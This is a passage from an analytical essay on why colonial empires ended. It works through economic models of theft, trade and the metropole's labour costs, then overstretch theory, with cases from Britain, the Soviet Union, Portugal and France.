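Here φ (phi) measures how much an hour of theft achieves, so good policing lowers it.

When a colony's population is small, labour is scarce, wages are high and nobody steals. Each extra family lowers wages and raises the colonial company's profits. But lower wages make honest work less attractive, and higher profits leave more to steal. Eventually an hour of theft pays as well as an hour of work. After that, total hours worked stop growing and all the additional time goes into theft. Wages stay flat, and net profits fall by the same amount with each extra family.

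Suppose that wages make up half of output and φ is 0.1. Theft begins when there are 10 families for each farm, takes half of the profits at 15 and takes all of them at 20. If running the colony costs a third of what the companies earned at their peak, the colony starts to cost more than it earns at about 17 families per farm. A metropole unwilling to subsidise it would then give it up.

In the model, a colony stays profitable for longer when a single company employs everyone. A small farmer deciding whether to hire one more worker ignores the effect on theft across the colony, because most of the benefit goes to other farmers. A mining company that owns everything gets the whole benefit, so it employs people for all their time and pays them just enough to make theft unprofitable. This eliminates subversion, though profits still eventually fall as the population grows.

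Grossman and Iyigun think this explains where the revolts happened. Subversion was intense in Algeria, Kenya, British India, Indochina and the Dutch East Indies, where many farms competed for workers. It was minor in the Belgian Congo, Northern Rhodesia, British West Africa and French sub-Saharan Africa, where a few large companies dominated employment.

This pattern rests on only nine colonies or groups of colonies. Grossman and Iyigun inferred the type of labour market from general histories and ran no statistical test. Other differences between the colonies could produce much the same pattern. In Algeria and Kenya, for example, European settlers had taken land that local farmers wanted back, which is a more direct reason to revolt than the structure of the labour market. The model also leaves out political motives. Grossman and Iyigun say that their main results would hold if the rebels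 were trying to seize the farms and drive out the metropole, but even then the rebels would be acting for income.

The population explanation fits fairly well with Strang's finding that old colonies were no more likely than young ones to leave their empires. The populations of many colonies grew quickly in the same decades of the twentieth century, regardless of when Europeans had arrived, so these colonies could have become burdens at about the same time.

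*The Profitability of Colonialism* (Grossman and Iyigun, 1993) models how a metropole responds when theft in a colony suddenly becomes more effective. A small change makes no difference. After a larger one, the metropole allows enough new investment to raise wages until people go back to work. After a still larger one, it may abandon the colony, although staying for a while can be worthwhile because the capital already there can't be moved. In the model, then, investment in some colonies rises just before the metropole gives them up. France similarly spent more on its African colonies after 1946, before giving them up, but its development money was public, while the investors in the model are private companies.

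### Trade with somebody else

Rebellion is also more attractive if the colony can trade with other powers afterwards. *The sustainability of empire in a global perspective* (Bonfatti 2017) models a colony that sells raw materials, buys manufactured goods, and loses its trade with the metropole if it rebels. Other powers are more willing to trade with the colony when they have plenty of manufactures to sell, or when their own colonies supply too few raw materials. The metropole most wants to stop its colony from trading with outsiders under the same conditions, which gives the colony another reason to rebel.

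Bonfatti applies this to two waves of revolt in the Americas. After France lost Canada and Louisiana in 1763, its remaining American colonies were short of food, and French trade policy became more open to food from British North America. When the thirteen colonies rebelled a little over a decade later, British sanctions hurt their exports, but sales to the French and other European empires helped them recover. For Latin America, the change was Britain's industrial revolution, which gave Britain more manufactures to sell and made it more open to foreign raw materials just as Spanish and Portuguese trade restrictions were becoming more costly to the colonies.

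The model applies most directly to colonies that forced their way out, as Bonfatti presents it. It also bears on why metropoles gave up colonies, because a metropole has to offer more, or repress harder, to keep a colony that can sell its goods elsewhere, as most could after 1945.

### When the metropole's own labour becomes too valuable

Population and trade change what the dependent can do, but Erik Gartzke and Dominic Rohner focus mainly on the metropole. In *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development* (2011), they argue that rich states lost interest in conquest because their people had more worthwhile things to do.

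In their model a state, N, has one unit of labour and divides it between production at home, L, and appropriation, F, which means taking and holding other people's wealth by force:

L + F = 1

Home production is αL^a K_N^b, where L is labour and K_N is the capital at home, such as factories and machines. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and to capital, and α is productivity, the output the state gets from a given amount of both.

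The target society, S, has capital K_S, which includes anything worth seizing. The share of it that N captures is

1/2 + θ(ρF − ρ_S D)

D is the labour S puts into defence. ρ (rho) measures how effective N's fighting and policing are, and ρ_S is the same measure for S. θ (theta) measures how much the balance of fighting effort affects the division. If the two efforts are equally effective, each side gets half.

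The state moves labour from one use to the other until the last unit earns the same in both. One more unit of labour at home adds aαK_N^b L^(a−1) to production, and one more unit of appropriation brings in θρK_S. Setting these equal gives the best amount of labour to keep at home:

L* = [aαK_N^b / (θρK_S)]^(1/(1−a))

The remaining labour, 1 − L*, goes into empire. If the formula gives 1 or more, all labour stays at home and there is no appropriation.

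Suppose a = 0.5, K_N = 1, θ = 0.4, ρ = 0.8 and K_S = 2. The value of b makes no difference because K_N is 1. When α is 1, the fraction inside the brackets is 0.5/0.64, or about 0.78. Since 1/(1−a) is 2, squaring the fraction gives L* = 0.61, so F is 0.39. If productivity rises by a fifth, to α = 1.2, the fraction becomes 0.6/0.64, or about 0.94, L* rises to 0.88 and F falls to 0.12. A 20 percent gain in productivity therefore cuts the effort put into empire by more than two-thirds, even though the dependent is as rich and as easy to fight as before. No real state has put 39 percent of its labour into empire, so only the direction and steepness of the change are meaningful.

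A young man in a garrison produces nothing at home. The economy loses more output if he could have been working in a modern factory than if he would have been digging a field, and it loses that output even if he is a conscript on low pay.

Gartzke and Rohner treat sabotage and non-cooperation, such as Gandhi's campaigns in India, as a fall in the metropole's effectiveness, ρ, so the equation also covers the defection of intermediaries. With α back at 1, lowering ρ from 0.8 to 0.7 cuts F from 0.39 to 0.20, and at 0.625 appropriation stops. A fairly small loss of cooperation can therefore reduce F as much as a large rise in productivity does.

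The two causes probably strengthen each other in a way the model leaves out. High wages in Britain mattered much more once Britain had to send its own people, rather than rely on Malayans and Kenyans to do most of the policing for local pay.

Actual metropoles adjusted less smoothly than the state in the model, which immediately puts in less effort when control becomes harder. France after 1945 put in far more. The equation better describes where a state will end up than how it gets there. A government may fight hard for years because it expects to restore the old form of control, which took less effort, or because its leaders would lose office if they gave up.

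### Why exit might be sudden

Another problem with the basic model is that it predicts empires shrink gradually as productivity rises, while most European colonies in Africa became independent within about fifteen years. Gartzke and Rohner deal with this in an appendix by adding a fixed cost, W, that the state pays if it has any empire at all, such as the cost of a colonial ministry or a chain of naval bases. The state then compares its best result with an empire, minus W, to what it would produce if everybody stayed at home.

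With the same numbers, suppose for simplicity that the dependent's defence is constant and just strong enough to keep everything if the metropole makes no effort. Before the fixed cost, the net gain from empire is 0.031 when α is 1 but only 0.0025 when α is 1.2. A fixed cost of 0.01 would therefore leave a gain when α is 1 and a loss when α is 1.2.

| Productivity α | Effort F with no fixed cost | Effort F with a fixed cost of 0.01 |
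|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1.15 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1.28 | 0 | 0 |

Without a fixed cost, the effort declines gradually. With a fixed cost, it falls to about 0.23 when α reaches 1.12 and then drops to zero, because the remaining empire no longer earns enough to cover the overhead. Likewise, when a metropole releases some colonies, the rest have to cover the cost of the ministry and the bases, so each departure makes the next more likely.

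This could help explain why governments that had planned for decades of gradual change left within a few years. But the effect is less reliable than the table suggests. When the dependent can adjust its defence, a metropole that fights less also meets less resistance, so it captures more for each unit of effort. Gartzke and Rohner acknowledge that higher productivity may then make empire more attractive overall. With the numbers above and α at 1, higher productivity makes empire less attractive only if labour's weight relative to capital in the dependent's economy is below about 28 percent, which seems low for a farming colony. The idea of a shared overhead is sound, but productivity growth alone may not make a state withdraw.

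Gartzke and Rohner also consider the rival explanation that nationalism ended the empires. They accept that nationalism made occupation harder by weakening the metropole's forces and strengthening the rebels. They add that some of this nationalism may have resulted from decolonization, as ambitious local politicians saw independence coming and positioned themselves to take over. They conclude that nationalism hastened the end of the empires but didn't cause it. Nationalism had spread around the world by the 1930s, but the empires lasted another generation. They also cite Chechnya, Iraq and Palestine, where occupying states persisted against strong nationalist resistance because they thought the purpose justified it.

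This argument is weaker than it looks, because even if nationalist ideas were everywhere by the 1930s, only some places had mass parties, trade unions or armed movements. Wimmer and Feinstein's finding about national organisations suggests this difference mattered a good deal.

### The statistical test

Gartzke and Rohner test their theory on country-years (one country observed in one year) from 1816 to 1992. Their main result is that states with more capital-intensive armies, meaning more equipment and spending per soldier, had fewer colonies.

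This fits the theory because a rich state tends to replace expensive soldiers with machines, and most military machines are poor at occupation. Bombers can destroy an army but can't check identity cards or find out who is feeding the guerrillas. Britain used aircraft and artillery comparatively little in Malaya, and Komer attributes much of its success there to police intelligence and food control.

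Democracies also appear to have fewer colonies in the simpler versions of the test, but the apparent effect disappears in models that account for more of the other differences between countries. So these data don't support the common view that democracy in itself makes states give up colonies, though they can't rule out that particular elections or parties mattered.

It is unclear how far the main result can be trusted. The theory is about what a soldier's labour would have been worth at home, how well occupation works and how much there is to seize, and nobody has measured any of these for the whole world since 1816. Researchers have to rely on national totals instead, much as Wimmer and Feinstein did for their index of power. Spending per soldier, for example, rises when a state buys tanks, but also when it buys nuclear missiles or pays its troops more.

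Causation could also run the other way. Garrisoning colonies takes a lot of infantry, so a state that gives up its colonies can send the infantry home, and what remains of its army will look more capital-intensive. Britain decided in 1957 to end conscription and rely more on nuclear weapons, while it was preparing to leave much of Africa. Both changes would appear in the data, but we couldn't tell from the data which one made the other possible.

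Another difficulty is that several trends coincided over these 177 years. Armies became more mechanised, economies became more productive, holding colonies became less respectable, and overseas empires almost disappeared. Any two long trends will tend to be correlated. Statistical controls can remove some of this correlation, but most colonies belonged to a handful of empires, so thousands of country-years contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests. A finding that mechanised armies held more colonies would have counted against the theory. The actual result is consistent with it, but does not show that richer armies caused empires to end.

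### What could make empire pay again

Empire could return under Gartzke and Rohner's model. Effort put into appropriation rises if productivity at home falls, or if the things an occupier can seize become more valuable. Minerals and farmland are easier to seize than the skills of an educated workforce, so conquest would be more tempting if raw materials became scarce and expensive. Empire could also return if military technology lowered the cost of occupation, which the model represents as a higher ρ.

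With α at 1.2, for example, raising ρ from 0.8 to 1 would increase F from 0.12 to 0.44, which is higher than it was before productivity rose. A modest improvement in the means of control could therefore undo the effect of a good deal of economic growth.

AI systems would lower the cost of control if they did the work of constables, informers and tax clerks, who in the colonial empires were nearly always local people and could change sides. More powerful weapons would not be enough, since Britain and France were already far better armed than the people who rebelled against them. But the same AI systems might also raise productivity at home, which in the model draws labour away from empire.

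## Does overstretch force a power to retreat?

A state is overstretched when its commitments abroad exceed the resources it can keep supplying. This can happen even if the state has enough resources to hold and defend any one of its dependents. Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) and Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) turned this idea into a general explanation of why great powers retreat.

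### Commitments that outgrow the economy

In Gilpin's account, a rising state expands as long as each further gain in influence is worth more than it costs. It stops expanding when the two are equal, but the cost of holding its position keeps rising. Rivals copy the weapons and methods that gave the state its lead, so it has to spend more to stay ahead. Its allies leave most of the common defence to it. Its own citizens get used to prosperity and want more consumption and public services, which leaves less for investment and the armed forces. Kennedy describes a similar pattern among the great powers since 1500 but puts more emphasis on how military spending harms growth. An economy that invests less grows more slowly, and the same commitments then take a larger share of it.

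The burden is a ratio:

burden = cost of commitments ÷ national income

Suppose a power's commitments cost 5 percent of national income, and that cost grows by 4 percent a year while the economy grows by 2 percent. Even if nothing goes wrong in any dependent, the commitments will take 7.4 percent of national income after 20 years and about 10 percent after 36.

Overstretch concerns the strain on a state's resources as a whole, rather than whether a given dependent loses money. Those resources include some that nobody can assign to one territory, such as a fleet, a reserve of trained divisions or a stock of foreign currency. A government might give up a profitable dependent because it needs the garrison more urgently elsewhere, and keep a worthless one that needs no garrison. The theory therefore predicts that an overstretched state will cut something, but not what. The state could raise taxes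 or trim its contribution to an alliance before it freed any colony. Gilpin himself thought retrenchment, a deliberate cut in foreign commitments, was hazardous for a declining state, because allies and rivals would take it as a sign of weakness.

### How often declining powers cut back

In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) argue that retrenchment is more common and more successful than this suggests. They ranked the great powers by share of world economic output and found 18 occasions since 1870 when one of them fell in the ranking and did not regain its place for at least five years. A state could enter the sample while growing quickly if another grew faster.

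*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their Belfer Center summary for policymakers, gives the main results. Between 11 and 15 of the 18 declining powers retrenched. Over five years, the average declining power cut its military personnel by 0.8 percent, while other great powers added 2.1 percent. Its military spending rose by 2.2 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers. Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state.

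The speed of the decline was the best predictor of how much a state cut back. States that declined faster were more likely to drop risky commitments, rely on other states and reduce military spending. States in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, about twice the usual number. Democracies and autocracies cut back about equally often, which counts against the idea that voters and lobbies make retreat impossible.

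In a later book with 16 cases, MacDonald and Parent identified four conditions that make retrenchment easier, which they summarise in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East* (2024). Retrenchment is easier when local allies can take over the burden, when one commitment can lapse without endangering others, and when defence is easier than conquest, so rivals gain little from a vacuum. It is also easier when the declining state already ranks low among the great powers, because waiting is riskier for it. This last condition suggests that the leading power has the least reason to hurry. Every state with at least three of the four conditions retrenched, compared with 44 to 67 percent of the rest.

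The evidence that retrenchment works is thin. On the broader count, six of the 15 states that retrenched later regained their old rank, and none of the three that did not retrench regained theirs. But even if those three had the same 40 percent chance of recovery, all three would fail about one time in five.

Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, accepts the general argument but objects to measuring decline by GDP alone. By this measure neither the United States nor China has ever declined, although Americans worried about decline in the 1970s and tens of millions of Chinese starved during the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962. Zelikow points out that governments act on what they believe about their position. In July 1914 Russia's growing strength alarmed German leaders, but the GDP ranking did not reflect their fear. A government in trouble may also become more aggressive, as China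 did when it denounced Moscow and attacked India during the famine. MacDonald and Parent reply that GDP is objective and that other indicators do not carry over from one period or country to another. That is a fair defense, but their method still leaves out these cases. Their sample also mixes hegemonic powers with mid-level states, as Defense One (2018) notes, and a state that loses first place may not react like one that slips from fifth to sixth.

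A state can do everything that MacDonald and Parent count as retrenchment without giving up control of any dependents. Britain eased the strain on its forces by allying with Japan in 1902 and settling its colonial quarrels with France in 1904. As part of the settlement, France stopped obstructing British control of Egypt, and Britain accepted France's ambitions in Morocco. This saved both powers effort and left their dependents less able to play one against the other.

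### Britain from 1945 to 1947

Britain after the Second World War is a better test, because it was overstretched by almost any definition and gave up India, its largest dependent, within two years. It had troops in Germany, Greece, Palestine, Egypt, India and Southeast Asia. It had sold many of its foreign investments to pay for the war and converted export industries to making weapons, and it owed more than £3 billion abroad, much of it to India and Egypt.

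The United States had supplied Britain with food and equipment without immediate payment under Lend-Lease, but ended the programme in August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender. John Maynard Keynes, the British government's chief economic negotiator, warned ministers of a "financial Dunkirk" and went to Washington to ask for money. He secured a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 percent interest, on condition that Britain let foreigners exchange the sterling they earned for dollars. When Britain complied in July 1947, so many holders of sterling wanted dollars that the government had to suspend the exchange after five weeks.

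The loan also shows that an overstretched state can put off a retreat if somebody will lend to it. Without American money, Britain would have had to cut its forces abroad much more deeply in 1946.

India is an example of overstretch. British power had long depended heavily on the Indian Army, which Britain used from the Middle East to China. Indian taxpayers paid for most of it in peacetime. By early 1946 British commanders were no longer sure it would obey them. Their decision to put Indian officers who had fought on Japan's side on trial had caused protests across the country, and in February sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in Bombay and other ports.

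The Chiefs of Staff warned that if the Indian forces became unreliable, Britain would need to send five divisions of its own. To find them, it would have to give up other commitments that the Chiefs considered inescapable and slow the release of soldiers whom factories needed. India might have been worth five divisions, but Britain could not spare them because every available division was already committed elsewhere.

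Three decisions came within four days in February 1947, during a coal shortage that had closed much of British industry. On 18 February Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, announced that Britain would hand the problem of Palestine to the United Nations. Britain had about 100,000 troops there and could find no settlement that both Arabs and Jews would accept. On 20 February Clement Attlee, the prime minister, said that Britain would leave India by June 1948, and the new viceroy, Louis Mountbatten, later brought the date forward to August 1947. On 21 February British diplomats told Washington that Britain would stop supporting the governments of Greece and Turkey at the end of March.

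This cluster of decisions is hard to explain without overstretch, since the three places had little else in common, but overstretch explains the timing better than the decisions themselves. Britain had already offered India postwar self-government in 1942, when it needed Indian support against Japan. In Greece, it had good reason to expect the United States to take over, as it did. Bevin himself complained to Attlee in January 1947 that fixing a date for leaving India was defeatist and would damage Britain's position elsewhere. Attlee replied that Bevin had offered no practical alternative.

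The same government also took on new burdens. It decided secretly in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb, introduced peacetime conscription, and sent reinforcements to Malaya when a revolt began there in 1948. Malaya's rubber and tin earned dollars, which Britain badly needed. So the shortage of money that pushed Britain out of India and Palestine also gave it a reason to fight for Malaya.

### Ministers who saw the strain and stayed

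The crisis of 1947 passed, but the imbalance remained. *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire 1951-1957* (Goldsworthy 1994) reprints two papers in which the British government described its overstretch in terms close to Gilpin's.

Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, wrote the first in June 1952. He told the Cabinet that its policies at home and abroad were placing a burden on the economy that it could not meet, and that Britain had no reserve for unforeseen obligations. But he argued against abandoning any major commitment, for four reasons. The Soviet Union would fill the vacuum. Britain would lose influence over the Commonwealth, the United States and Europe. Its trade might suffer. Its prestige would also fall, and once that began, "there is no knowing where it will stop".

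He proposed to reduce some obligations, share others and pass a few minor ones to friends. He thought Britain could no longer defend the Middle East alone and hoped to bring in the Americans and other allies. He treated spending on colonial development as outside the paper's scope.

The policy had some success. By 1956 Britain had withdrawn its garrisons from Austria and Trieste and agreed to leave its base on the Suez Canal, where it had kept some 80,000 men. Winston Churchill, prime minister until 1955, found even this hard because he thought that whatever happened at Suez would shape events across Africa and the Middle East. In MacDonald and Parent's terms, he believed that Britain's commitments depended on one another. A government that believes this fears losing far more elsewhere than it would save by leaving one place, so being overstretched may make it more reluctant to leave.

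Officials of the Treasury, the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence wrote the second paper in June 1956. They said that since the war "we have tried to do too much". Britain had managed only with £3 billion in foreign help. Its gold and dollar reserves stood at £800 million, against short-term debts of £3,742 million. It was running an external deficit of £100 million a year and needed a surplus of £300 million to be reasonably safe.

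The officials did not conclude that Britain should give up its colonies, and their figures show why. Defence cost £1,500 million a year, well over a third of the government spending they were reviewing, and most of it went on forces facing the Soviet Union in Europe. Grants to the colonies averaged about £30 million. Ending them all would have saved the equivalent of only 2 percent of the defence budget, plus whatever Britain spent on colonial garrisons. To deal with the overstretch, Britain had to persuade its NATO allies to accept smaller British forces in Europe. In Africa the officials wanted Britain to do more on police, intelligence and education, because preventing another revolt like Mau Mau would cost much less than suppressing one. Macmillan's audit of the colonies a year later found the economic arguments evenly balanced, which is consistent with these figures.

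Britain's next moves suggest that a government can understand it is overstretched and still not retreat. Eden, by then prime minister, had accepted that Britain must spend within its means and that the threat to its influence was now mainly political and economic. In March 1956 the king of Jordan dismissed the British general who commanded his army, and Eden asked officials to consider reoccupying Suez to repair the damage to British prestige. On 23 July the ministers reviewing Britain's commitments received a report on protecting British interests in the Middle East by non-military means. Three days later Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The government shelved the review, and in the autumn it sent an army to Egypt.

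The British government did not announce until January 1968 that it would withdraw most of its forces from Southeast Asia and the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971. Another sterling crisis had forced it to devalue the pound two months earlier.

### Why Moscow let Eastern Europe go

The Soviet Union's loss of Eastern Europe in 1989 is one of the clearest cases of a great power giving up control over its dependents. At the start of that year it had more than half a million soldiers in the region, most of them in East Germany. It had used force to keep control of East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In June 1989 the Polish opposition movement Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest, and by September Poland had a government led by a non-Communist. Hungary opened its border to the West. When the Berlin Wall fell in November, Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.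 No army had beaten the Soviet Union, and none of its client states could have resisted it for long.

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) calls the Soviet position arguably the worst case of imperial overstretch in modern history. The weaker challenger carried the heaviest burdens in the Cold War, whereas Gilpin and Kennedy expected the leading power to do so. Even on a generous estimate, the Soviet economy was never more than 57 percent as large as the American one. Defence took 15 to 20 percent of Soviet GDP in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the Soviet economy grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the American one. Britain's politicians and industrialists had been alarmed by a smaller gap, when British growth trailed Germany's by 0.8 points a year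 between 1893 and 1913.

The Eastern European clients added to the burden. Their annual growth fell from 3.2 percent in the 1970s to 0.9 percent in the early 1980s, and Moscow lent heavily to Poland, East Germany and Bulgaria after the Polish crisis of 1980–81.

### How large was the subsidy?

The best-known estimates of what Eastern Europe cost come from two economists, Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous, who published a book on the subject in 1983. The Soviet Union mostly sold its clients oil, gas and raw materials, and mostly bought their machinery and consumer goods. Marrese and Vanous compared the prices in this trade with what the same goods would have fetched on the world market:

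subsidy = (world price − price charged) × Soviet exports + (price paid − world price) × Soviet imports

Moscow charged Eastern Europe too little for oil and paid it too much for poor machinery, so it gave a subsidy on both its exports and its imports. *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies*, a newspaper article, gives an estimated total of $21.7 billion for 1980, about twice the 1979 figure. Marrese and Vanous thought Moscow was buying loyalty and military security. If so, the subsidy was a cost of control, much like the salary a colonial government paid a chief.

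Critics objected that nobody knew what East European machinery was worth. If the Soviet Union paid 100 for a machine that would have sold for 50 in the West, the subsidy was 50, but if the machine would have sold for 75, the subsidy was only 25. They also argued that any group of countries that trades behind a common barrier will develop its own prices. Poland might appear to subsidise Hungary whenever it exchanged coal for Hungarian buses, but nobody supposes that Poland was buying Hungary's loyalty.

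I think this second objection weakens the claim about the motive more than the claim about the cost. Moscow could have sold at least some of the oil for dollars, whatever its reasons for not doing so, but it could not have sold all of it at the going price, because so much extra oil would have pushed the price down.

Timing is a bigger problem for explaining 1989 by the subsidy. From 1975 the Soviet bloc set its oil price each year at the average world price of the previous five years. Suppose oil costs $12 a barrel for five years and then jumps to $30. The clients still pay $12 that year, and the Soviet Union forgoes $18 on each barrel. If the price stays at $30 for five years and then falls to $15, the clients pay $30 that year, twice the world price.

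The Soviet subsidy on oil sold to Eastern Europe swelled after the price rises of the 1970s and shrank in the 1980s, and in 1986 the world price collapsed. That November, the CIA's *USSR-Eastern Europe* (1986) reported that the clients were delivering substantially more goods for roughly the same Soviet exports. Brooks and Wohlforth, drawing on Randall Stone's research, instead describe the subsidies as close to intolerable by the mid-1980s. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since Soviet officials complained mainly about the quality of the goods they received. But the trade subsidy was probably near its largest around 1980, when Moscow was determined to keep Poland Communist, and much smaller when it gave up control of the country.

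### Decline or Gorbachev?

Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that what Gorbachev and his advisers called "new thinking" was largely a response to decline. Many scholars attribute the end of the Cold War to this set of ideas, which included common security with the West and freedom of choice for other nations. Soviet growth slowed sharply in the mid-1970s, and records of Politburo meetings from 1980 to 1984 are full of worried remarks about the country's relative power. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, notes that Wohlforth dated the arrival of new policy ideas among the top leaders to 1982–83, before Gorbachev took over.

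Their best evidence concerns people who had no sympathy with Gorbachev's ideas. In 1982 Leonid Brezhnev lectured his generals about controlling spending, and he and his two successors capped the growth of the military budget. In 1980–81 Brezhnev and his colleagues privately ruled out sending troops into Poland because they thought it beyond Soviet means. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, who joined the attempted coup against him in 1991, later acknowledged how far the Americans had pulled ahead in electronics. The Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers in 1987, while the United States made more than 8 million.

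The historian Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, faults this account for favouring material causes and excluding others, especially the influence of the new thinkers. On this view, a different leader with the same economic reports could have acted quite differently.

The two sides are partly explaining different things. Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain why the Soviet Union chose retrenchment over its existing foreign policy, and their evidence on this is strong. Any Soviet leader in 1985 would have wanted a smaller military budget and less generous terms for the clients. But Moscow could have made those savings and kept its clients by charging more for oil, bringing some divisions home, and leaving enough troops to protect Communist governments that had large police forces of their own.

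In 1981, Soviet leaders pressed the Polish government to crush Solidarity, and in December General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law. This was a cheaper way for Moscow to keep control than sending troops. In 1989, Gorbachev accepted a non-Communist government there. The Soviet economy was weaker by then, but the decline seems too small to explain such a different choice. China's leaders governed a much poorer country, yet they sent the army against protesters in Beijing on the day of Poland's election.

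Soviet decline explains why the government was looking for savings, but Gorbachev's ideas better explain why it did not use force to keep Eastern Europe. He wanted Western credit, trade and arms agreements, and he would have lost all three after a massacre in Leipzig. These were material interests too, but they mattered so much to him because he had already decided that the Soviet Union's future lay in cooperation with the West. His objection to force was not absolute. Soviet troops killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989, Baku in 1990 and Vilnius in 1991, all within Soviet borders. Gorbachev also seems to have expected reformed Communist parties to survive in Eastern Europe, so he may not have understood until late in 1989 how much he was giving up.

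### Portugal, poor and late

Portugal's record in Africa suggests that a shortage of resources does not force a power to retreat. Portugal was among the poorest countries in Western Europe, and its colonies were many times its size. Yet it held on to Angola and Mozambique for more than a decade after Britain and France had given up most of their African territories, and it left only after the coup of 1974.

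Portugal was less overstretched, by Gilpin's definition, than its poverty suggests. Its economy grew by about 6 percent a year in the 1960s, so the cost of its wars could rise quickly without taking a much larger share of national income. The Soviet burden was far heavier, though the Soviet figure covers all defence spending and the Portuguese figure covers only the wars.

Portugal also had few other commitments competing for its soldiers. Britain's Chiefs of Staff had to weigh five divisions in India against the needs of Germany and the Middle East, and the Soviet Union had to match the United States in several regions and in every major class of weapon. Portugal could leave the defence of Europe largely to NATO, and it sent troops and equipment to Africa that it had promised to the alliance. Britain gave up Greece and Palestine and kept Malaya, but Portugal had no sizeable lesser commitment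 that it could drop to save Angola.

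## When do politics at home release a dependent, and when do they block release?

In March 1956 France recognised the independence of Morocco and Tunisia. That same month its parliament voted by a large majority to give the government special powers against the rebellion in Algeria, which lies between them. France had one treasury and one army for all three, so overstretch can't explain why it treated them differently. Morocco and Tunisia were protectorates, whereas Algeria was legally part of France, and its European inhabitants, about a million people, elected members of the parliament in Paris.

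Kahler (1984), in *Decolonization in Britain and France*, argues that by the 1950s the colonies mattered too little to either economy for economics to determine whether to keep them, so politics decided. Macmillan's officials had similarly judged the economic arguments evenly matched. When a country as a whole has little to gain or lose, a minority that cares intensely can decide the outcome.

### Who pays and who gains

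Suppose that keeping a colony costs a country of 45 million people 900 million francs a year, and that one million settlers gain 450 million from it. The country loses 450 million a year overall. But the cost is only 20 francs per person, while each settler gains 450, so the settlers will follow every debate, fund newspapers and vote on this issue alone, while most taxpayers will hardly think about it.

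On these figures the government could pay the settlers everything they stood to lose and still save half the money. Britain did something similar in Kenya in the 1960s, when a scheme funded largely by British loans and grants bought more than a million acres from European farmers for African families to settle. Such a bargain is harder when settlers fear losing more than income, because no government could compensate them for losing their status as the ruling race. Lee and Paine (2024), in *Mass Franchise Expansion after 1945*, argue that white settlers saw political power for non-whites as a threat to their social status as well as their economic privileges.

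Companies varied more in their sensitivity to political change, which Kahler links to the kind of business they ran. A large trading house with branches in several countries could sell cloth and buy cocoa under an African government much as it had under a British one, while a farmer in the Kenyan highlands could not take his land with him if he left.

Settlers were also too few to matter in most places. Lee estimated on the People Power Politics Podcast (2024) that whites made up less than 0.1 percent of the population in most colonies. In one or two dozen colonies they made up about 1 to 10 percent, and there they often won elected councils early and then fought to keep everyone else out. Paine gave an extreme example from the West Indies, where white minorities abolished their own legislatures in the mid-nineteenth century because they feared the black majority would gain seats.

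France's wars in Indochina and Algeria give no sign that conscription alone makes a democracy abandon a colonial war quickly. Conscription might be expected to have that effect because, while taxes spread the cost of a colony thinly, conscription puts much of the burden of war on young men and their families, who then have as strong a reason to organise as the settlers do. France fought in Indochina with professional soldiers, foreign legionnaires and colonial troops, and it sent more than a million conscripts to Algeria, yet each war lasted a little under eight years. The comparison is rough, because France suffered a major battlefield defeat in Indochina and had far more settlers in Algeria.

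### Citizens and subjects

In *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* (1992), Strang argues that a sharp line between metropole and dependent appears only when people believe that political authority comes from the community. Under a hereditary king, Castilians and Peruvians are both subjects. Once France bases its own government on the sovereignty of the French people, it has to explain why Algerians are not sovereign in Algeria.

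A state founded on popular sovereignty finds it awkward to deny its colonies' claim to self-government, and it tends to set up colonial legislatures, where local politicians can press that claim. In the Gold Coast, Kwame Nkrumah's party won the 1951 election while the British held him in prison. The governor released him and asked him to lead the government's business in the new assembly. Britain could still have refused independence, but it would have had to overrule an election it had organised.

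Strang uses the sociologist T. H. Marshall's division of citizenship into legal, political and social rights to describe the widening gap between Europeans and colonised peoples. He thinks legal inequality mattered least because weak colonial states often left disputes between local people to local law. The gap in political and social rights grew as Europeans won the vote, pensions and public health care. In the Algerian Assembly that France created in 1947, for example, half of the 120 seats were for an electorate made up mostly of Europeans and half were for some eight million Muslims.

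The metropole could close the gap by giving its colonial subjects full citizenship, but then they might outvote it. More people lived in France's colonies in 1946 than in France, and the former prime minister Édouard Herriot warned that equal votes would make France the colony of its former colonies. Metropoles accepted full incorporation where the dependent's population was small. France made Martinique, Guadeloupe, Réunion and French Guiana departments in 1946, and the United States admitted Hawaii as a state in 1959.

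Strang tested his ideas with event-history analysis, which follows each dependency year by year until it becomes independent or the study ends. The analysis estimates how each characteristic multiplies the yearly rate of independence:

rate = base rate × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a characteristic of the dependency, its metropole or the period, such as how far the metropole has extended the vote at home, and each b measures the effect of that x. If b is 0.69 for a characteristic that is either present or absent, its presence doubles the rate. If the rate doubled from 4 to 8 percent a year, half the dependencies would leave in about 8 years instead of about 17.

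Strang's 1994 study applied this method to British and French dependencies to compare how the two countries' institutions shaped the break-up of their empires. His 1992 analysis covered more empires. It found that decolonization in the British, American and French empires came from the internal conflict between political theory and colonial practice, while the Spanish and Portuguese empires, which rested on dynastic principles, dissolved under outside pressure. This difference faded when popular sovereignty became the accepted model nearly everywhere.

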